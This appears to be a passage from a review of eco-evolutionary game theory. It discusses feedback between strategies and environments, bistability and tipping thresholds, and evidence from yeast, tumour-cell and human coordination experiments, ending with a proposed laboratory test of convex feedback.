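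The clearest examples combine a Stag Hunt in the depleted environment with a Snowdrift game in the replete one. Full defection with an exhausted resource is stable in all four cases below.

| Depleted game | Replete game | θ | Other lasting outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(−1, 3) | G(1, −3) | 2 | 75% cooperators, resource full |
| G(−3, 3) | G(1, −3) | 0.2 | 83% cooperators, resource at 86% |
| G(−1, 3) | G(1, −3) | 0.2 | Permanent cycles |
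| G(−1, 3) | G(5, −3) | 0.2 | None |

In the first case, cooperators restore the resource fully, and the population settles at the mixed equilibrium of the replete Snowdrift game. In the second, the resource stops rising just before it is full, and the equilibrium game is again a Snowdrift. Ito and Yamamichi compare this case to experiments with yeast. In the fourth, the temptation to defect in the replete environment is so strong that the equilibrium game is a Stag Hunt, and cooperation collapses from any initial mix of cooperators and defectors.

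The cycles in the third case are less robust than they appear in the table. They occur because both dilemma strengths are exactly zero at the interior equilibrium, which is unlikely in a real population. The frozen game therefore neither damps nor amplifies the cycles, so their size depends on where the population starts. A small change in any payoff would generally make them grow or shrink.

In these cases, the starting share of cooperators and the starting level of the resource together determine which of the two outcomes occurs. The threshold is now a curve through the combinations of the two, and a population with many cooperators can still collapse if it starts with a nearly exhausted resource. A campaign to restore cooperation might therefore work better if it also replenished the resource.

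Ito and Yamamichi write that earlier studies of feedback-evolving games did not find bistability. This is true of the main case that Weitz and co-authors studied, but Tilman and colleagues had already reported bistability in 2020, including cases where a cycle and a uniform population are both possible. Ito and Yamamichi's classification is still useful because it covers every pairing of the four classes. It also confirms that a threshold and a stable mixture can exist without a curved feedback map, since both the payoffs and the effect on the resource are linear in these models.

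### Nonlinear risks and returns

Several other models include something nonlinear, but not always the feedback. In *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, the payoffs are nonlinear because a group averts a loss only if enough members contribute. The risk of that loss changes over time, rising when few people contribute and falling when many do. In the linear version, it follows

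dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − ρ) − ρ]

where r is the risk and u is how strongly defectors raise it relative to how strongly contributors lower it. In the other version, which the paper calls exponential, an S-shaped function replaces the square bracket, and the risk falls only when the share of contributors exceeds a level T.

A threshold and a stable mixture can occur together in both versions. With groups of six, a target of three contributors and a cost of 10% of the endowment, the linear version with u = 2 has a stable mixture in which 67% contribute and the risk is about 61%. The S-shaped version with T = 0.5 has a stable mixture in which half contribute and the risk is 32%. Full defection with certain loss is also stable in each case. If u is 4, contributions cannot stop the risk from rising to 100%, but about 74% of the population still contributes.

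The interior mixture is stable only if its share of contributors exceeds 40%, the level at which a contribution is most likely to be decisive in these groups. If the risk were fixed, the mixture would also be stable above this level and unstable below it. With u = 0.5, the equilibrium share is one third, and every simulated population ends in full defection. Close to the 40% threshold, the paper also finds stable oscillations alongside full defection.

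The paper concludes that the form of the feedback matters little. This is right for the two forms it compares, since each switches once from raising the risk to lowering it. But the game already has a threshold and a stable mixture when the risk is fixed and high enough, so the result doesn't show that nonlinear feedback creates them.

*Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control* (Wang, Zheng and Fu, 2020) models a public goods game in which the feedback itself is nonlinear. Cooperators and defectors again receive different multiplication factors, and the cooperators' factor changes at a rate that is a quadratic or cubic function of the two payoffs. When the payoffs are equal, this rate is zero and the share of cooperators also stops changing. The model therefore has a curve of equilibria instead of separate points, and parts of the curve can be stable and others unstable.

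In one quadratic example with groups of four, mixtures are stable only above a threshold share of cooperators. This threshold is 63% when the relative feedback speed is 0.1, 29% when it is 0.5 and 15% when it is 2. Faster feedback makes more mixtures stable, as in the condition for chimera states. A cubic function can produce two separate stable ranges, for example one between about 11% and 22% cooperators and another above 62%.

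Full defection is also stable in the quadratic examples, so a population can end with or without cooperation, depending on where it starts. This differs slightly from the pair of equilibria that superlinear feedback creates, because the other equilibria here form a curve. After a small disturbance, the population returns to the curve but not necessarily to the same point, and repeated disturbances could move it along the curve to its unstable part. The curve exists only because the feedback stops exactly when payoffs are equal. If the factor responded even slightly to anything else, most of these equilibria would disappear.

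*Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combines nonlinear payoffs with linear feedback. Each group plays one of two public goods games, the first in which each additional contributor adds more than the last, and the second in which each adds less. The environment is the probability of playing the second game, which rises as cooperation spreads.

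If this probability is fixed at a high value, a mixture of cooperators and defectors and full cooperation can both be stable, with a threshold between them. When the probability responds to cooperation, each set of parameters in the calculations has only one long-run outcome: full defection, full cooperation, a mixture or a cycle. Feedback therefore removes the threshold in this model. A population close to full cooperation mostly plays the game with diminishing returns, where defectors can do better, so full cooperation is stable only if contributing gives a higher payoff than defecting even under those conditions.

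Jiang and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to a mismatch between the sensitivity of the environment and the speed of evolution. Yet their condition for cycles does not include the speed of the feedback, though in their simulations that speed changes the size of the swings and how quickly the population settles. The condition does not depend on the speed because, as in the model of Weitz and colleagues, the environment does not damp its own movements near an interior equilibrium.

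### A trait that changes the game

Payoffs can also change because the players themselves evolve. Király, Varga and Garay (2026), in *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, model predators that hunt in pairs. Each predator either stalks its prey or chases it openly. Chasing is riskier but helps the partner, so it counts as cooperation. A predator's size determines how large its prey can be and how much it can eat, which in turn determine the payoffs of both strategies.

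Predator size evolves slowly through rare mutations, while behaviour quickly adapts to the current payoffs. In a numerical example, predators with a size between about 0.58 and 1 play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and all of them stalk. Larger predators catch prey too big to finish alone, and an unsuccessful partner can eat the leftovers. This lowers the risk of chasing and turns the game into Snowdrift. At a size of 1.2, predators chase with a probability of about 61%. Above about 1.41, one catch feeds both predators, and the game becomes Harmony, in which everybody chases.

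Predators that start above a size of 0.58 evolve to become larger, so a population can go from always stalking to a mixture of stalking and chasing, and then to always chasing. Predators that start below 0.58 become smaller, and hunting eventually stops being worthwhile. The threshold in this model is therefore a size rather than a share of cooperators. The mixture is stable at any given size but disappears as the predators evolve to be larger still. Each predator in the mixture uses both tactics, and all of them chase with the same probability.

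Because size changes so slowly, the frozen game predicts behaviour at any moment very well, but it doesn't show that the dilemma will eventually disappear. Király and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate what an evolving trait can do, not to describe lions or any other real predator, and other values might not lead to Harmony.

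## Evidence from microbes, cell cultures and human groups

When a single population settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors, researchers can tell that the mixture is stable, but not whether a threshold lies below it. To find both, they need to start several populations with different shares of cooperators.

The changes in share also give the payoff advantage. In the replicator equation,

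Δπ = d/dt ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)]

For cells, this is the difference between the two types' growth rates. Suppose cooperators rise from 30% to 40% of one culture in five days, and from 5% to 8% of another. Their average advantage is 0.09 per day in the first culture and slightly larger, 0.10 per day, in the second, even though their share rose less there.

### Yeast that share sugar

Yeast can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits it into glucose and fructose near the cell wall. The cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest diffuse away to other cells. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) describes how Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) created cheater strains that make no invertase and so avoid the burden of producing it. In most of their competitions, cooperators and cheaters ended up coexisting.

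The interaction resembles a Snowdrift game. When few cells make invertase, glucose is so scarce that keeping even 1% of the glucose it produces gives a cell an advantage. When many cells make it, glucose is plentiful and cheaters gain by not making invertase. Cooperators therefore spread when rare, and they need no minimum starting frequency to reach a stable mixture with cheaters.

Every growth cycle in these competitions began at the same population density, but a later experiment in Gore's laboratory let the density vary. Each day, the researchers moved 1/667 of each culture to fresh medium, so a population had to double more than nine times a day to maintain its size. For five days, they followed 60 cultures that started with different densities and cooperator shares. Some spiralled towards a mixture with 8.6% cooperators and about 57,800 cells per microlitre, and the others headed for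 extinction.

Whether a culture survives depends on both its density and its share of cooperators. In the researchers' model, all cells grow quickly only if there are enough cooperators per microlitre to supply the sugar. A culture with 1,000 cells per microlitre and 50% cooperators has as many cooperators per microlitre as one with 10,000 cells and 5%. Even a culture of only cooperators dies out if it starts too sparse.

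In the feedback models, the share of cooperators falls when it is below the threshold, but in the dying yeast cultures it rose, because cooperators could at least use a little of their own sugar. Δπ was therefore positive even as the cultures died. Density acts here like the environment in models with a second variable. Wang and colleagues designed their model of nonlinear feedback with this experiment in mind.

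Cheaters barely reduced the size of the surviving populations but made them much more fragile. The mixed cultures were only 3% less dense than cultures of pure cooperators, although they had one-twelfth as many cooperators. The researchers then diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold for one day, 48 times the usual dilution. All six pure cultures recovered, and all six mixed cultures died out.

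The speed of a change mattered too. When the researchers raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when the same change was made in two steps ten days apart. In the one-variable example with squared feedback, a sudden rise in D_r can collapse the mixture only if it passes the fold, because the old mixture at 56% lies above every possible new threshold. In yeast, however, a sudden change can leave the population on the side of the boundary that leads to collapse, even though a stable mixture still exists.

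### Tumour cells that share a growth factor

Cell cultures match the predicted pair of equilibria more closely. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics in neuroendocrine pancreatic cancer*, grew two cell lines from mouse pancreatic tumours. Producers secrete insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), which also helps neighbouring cells grow, while non-producers lack the gene for it.

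To measure the benefit, they added different amounts of IGF-II to cultures of non-producers. The growth rate followed an S-shaped curve as the concentration increased. Producers hardly responded to the extra IGF-II, presumably because they already made enough for themselves. At high concentrations, non-producers grew faster than producers, which indicates that making IGF-II slows growth. Non-producers also grew faster than producers in medium taken from producer cultures, so they could exploit what other cells had secreted.

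The researchers then mixed the two lines and varied the amount of serum, which contains nutrients and growth factors. More serum makes the cells' own IGF-II less valuable relative to the burden of producing it. Producers declined rapidly with 10% serum and increased with little serum. At intermediate levels the two types coexisted, except in some cultures that started with few producers, where the producers died out.

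The strongest evidence comes from cultures started with many different shares of producers. Archetti and colleagues labelled the producers with a fluorescent protein and measured how their share changed over five days. At lower serum levels, producers declined when they were below a critical share or extremely common, and increased in between. At high serum levels, they declined from every starting share. The measurements were also consistent with the critical share rising and the producers' share in the stable mixture falling as serum increases, until the two meet and vanish at a fold.

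Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, later fitted a model to these data. For cultures with 5% serum, they estimated a threshold near 23.5% producers and a stable mixture near 78.4%. These estimates are uncertain because nobody had measured how many neighbours share a cell's IGF-II, so Kimmel and colleagues tried every group size from 4 to 40. Their model also allows at most two interior equilibria, so the fit could not have revealed a third.

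An S-shaped benefit can produce both equilibria, as in Archetti's example with groups of ten cells. Here the researchers measured that shape separately from the changes in share, which makes the explanation much stronger than one based on the shares alone. The experiment therefore supports nonlinear group benefits, and gives no particular reason to think that the cells' pairwise payoffs shift from one game to another.

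The cultures present a social dilemma because a population of non-producers grows slowly, yet producers cannot invade it when they are rare. Archetti and colleagues found that cultures grew fastest with an intermediate share of producers, as their model predicted, rather than with producers alone.

The researchers suggest that a similar process could explain why some tumours relapse after treatment that removes growth factors. With less growth factor available, more producers would be needed for the same benefit, and the tumour might recover with a higher share of producers. Their experiments did not test this, since they used no such drug and grew the cells in a dish without blood vessels or immune cells.

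### Committed minorities and a naming convention

The best-known human experiment on tipping points concerns a convention, where no one gains by exploiting others. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and had to name it. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money otherwise. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon agreed on one name.

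The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of the population, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most participants adopted the new name. One matched pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name spread successfully only in the group with the additional one.

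Coordinating on either name earns the same payoff, so the new name's payoff advantage is zero when half the population uses it. The threshold in the sense used so far is therefore 50%, not 25%. If a quarter of ordinary participants tried the new name and could change back, most of their partners would still use the old one, and they would earn more by returning to it. Confederates never switch back, which keeps pressure on everyone else to adopt the new name.

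A short calculation shows how this lowers the number required. Centola and colleagues assume that people choose the name that would have served them best in their recent encounters, and find that memories of 9 to 13 encounters fit the behaviour well. Take a memory of 12, and let F(q) be the probability that most of the last 12 partners used the new name when its share of all choices is q, with ties counted as half. If the share of confederates is C, the group is at rest when

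q = C + (1 − C)F(q)

With 21% confederates, there is a stable state in which only about 2% of the other participants use the new name. As the confederate share C grows, this state moves towards an unstable one, and the two merge at a fold when C is about 24.2%. Above that threshold, the group must move to the new name. The threshold agrees with the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues obtain from simulations of large populations.

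The 25% figure therefore depends on memory and payoffs. Centola and colleagues stress that it is not universal, and in their model the critical minority is smaller when people have shorter memories. The experiment had only ten groups, too few to locate the tipping point precisely even in this setting.

This is a pure coordination game. It has a threshold but no social dilemma, because everyone does equally well whichever name the group adopts. It also has no stable mixture above the threshold. In the groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other participants had adopted the new name when observation ended. The model predicts that the groups below 100% would continue towards agreement rather than remain mixed.

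### A norm with adjustable penalties

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 participants into 54 groups, usually of 20. In each period, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green. Their payoffs depended explicitly on how many people had switched from blue to green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Individual preferences then changed at random times until everyone earned more from green, but participants could keep choosing blue out of habit.

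Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society chose the other colour. The first people to choose green therefore paid the most. Let ρ be the share choosing green, b the extra reward for green once everyone prefers it, and p the maximum penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green pays p(1 − ρ) with probability 1 − ρ, and someone who chooses blue pays pρ with probability ρ. The advantage of green is

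Δπ = b − p(1 − ρ)² + pρ² = b − p(1 − 2ρ)

The squared terms cancel, so Δπ is a straight line. It crosses zero at ½ − b/(2p), the tipping threshold that Andreoni and colleagues use. A constant penalty of p for every mismatch would change the payoff matrix but not Δπ, just as adding an insurance scheme for cooperators does.

This rising line gives a threshold but no stable mixture. The same would be true if the penalty were convex, for example proportional to the square or cube of the share choosing the other colour, because Δπ would curve but still rise at every share, so it could cross zero only once.

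The researchers set the threshold at 23%, 30% or 43% by changing b and p. Every society began with blue, so change required some people to switch before others did. Their model assumes that people differ in how many rounds sooner they expect the change to happen if they switch themselves. The main prediction uses a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for this number. About 56% of people would then switch without waiting for others when the threshold is 23%, and 31% would when it is 30%. Either group is large enough to tip the society. At a threshold of 43%, practically nobody would switch without waiting.

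Andreoni and colleagues report that in 96% of cases the model correctly predicted whether a society would change. When participants chose the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and harmful norms persisted. Expectations mattered as well as payoffs, since interventions that gave people a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most societies abandon the old norm.

This experiment is good evidence that thresholds can predict collective change, but it did not start societies at different shares of green to see where the direction of change reversed. Once everyone prefers green, the game is a Stag Hunt-type coordination game. Everyone is worse off if they all stay with blue, which makes the game a social dilemma under Peña and Nöldeke's definition. But nobody benefits from choosing blue when everyone else chooses green, so no temptation to free-ride could sustain a mixture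 of blue and green.

### Which experiments found both equilibria

| Experiment | Evidence on the payoff advantage | Threshold | Stable mixture above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, same density each cycle | Changes in share during competition | None in the cooperator share | A mixture, but no threshold below it |
| Yeast, varying density | Changes in share and density in 60 cultures | A boundary in density and share together | 8.6% cooperators |
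| Tumour cells, 5% serum | Changes in share from many starting shares | About 24% producers, from a fitted model | About 78% producers, from a fitted model |
| Naming convention | Set by the experimenters | Between 21% and 25% confederates | None |
| Blue and green norms | Set by the experimenters | Set at 23%, 30% or 43% | None |

Only the tumour cells had both a threshold share of cooperators and a stable mixture above that threshold. None of the five experiments compared linear with convex feedback while keeping the base and target games the same, so they do not test the main prediction of Quetti and colleagues.

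### A direct test of curvature

A laboratory experiment with people could make that comparison, for example with the payoffs below (in points). Only the two payoffs for pairs of one cooperator and one defector change as cooperation spreads.

| | Base game | Target game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 20 each | 20 each |
| Cooperator who meets a defector | 5 | 0 |
| Defector who meets a cooperator | 0 | 30 |
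| Both defect | 10 each | 10 each |

The base game is a Stag Hunt and the target game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The weight of the target game would equal the cooperator share in half the groups and the square of that share in the other half. The two rules give the following payoff advantages for cooperating.

| Cooperator share | Linear rule | Convex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| 30% | −1.3 | +1.4 |
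| 50% | −1.3 | +3.1 |
| 70% | −3.3 | +1.5 |
| 90% | −7.3 | −4.8 |

Under the linear rule, cooperation should decline whatever its starting share. The convex rule should produce a threshold at 22% cooperation and a stable mixture at about 77%. Cooperation should therefore rise towards the mixture in groups that start at 50%, fall towards it in groups that start at 90%, and disappear in groups that start at 10%. Everyone would earn about 15.8 points at the mixture, compared with 10 under full defection and 20 under full cooperation, so the group would still face a dilemma.

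The experimenters could set the starting shares by assigning each participant's choice for the opening rounds. After that, everyone must be free to change, because confederates with fixed choices would shift the threshold, as they did in the naming experiment. Paying participants their average score against all other members would remove the effect of being paired with a lucky or unlucky partner, and letting only a random quarter of the group revise their choices each round would reduce overshooting.

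The experiment would need 960 people, slightly fewer than Andreoni and colleagues recruited, to run four groups of 40 for each combination of rule and starting share (10%, 50% or 90%). If participants imitate one another with w = 1 and ten points count as one unit of payoff, the earlier formula suggests that about 15% of convex groups starting at 10% would still cross the threshold by chance. People might also cooperate out of kindness or to influence later rounds, which would move the equilibria. Groups playing the base game with fixed payoffs could show how large these effects are.

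Another possible confound is that the convex rule gives the target game less weight overall, averaging one third across all cooperator shares instead of one half. A difference between the rules might therefore reflect a weaker Prisoner's Dilemma and not the curvature. To separate the two, further groups could use a linear rule with a weight of two thirds of the cooperator share. This rule has the same average weight as the convex rule, but it should produce a threshold at 30% and a rise towards full cooperation above it, without a stable mixture at 77%.

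The same experiment could test whether feedback stabilises a chimera state. At the predicted mixture, a cooperator who meets a defector earns about 2 points and the defector about 18, so the game at equilibrium is a Stag Hunt. Once the convex groups had settled, the experimenters could fix the payoffs at these values in half of them. Those groups should drift towards full cooperation or full defection, while the others should stay near 77%.

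Tumour cells would allow a related test in which strategies spread by reproduction. Researchers could measure the share of producers each time they transferred the cells, then set the serum level by a linear or convex rule, rising from a low level when producers were rare to 10% when they were common. The results would be harder to interpret than those from people, because cultures at lower serum levels can have a threshold and a stable mixture even without this added feedback.
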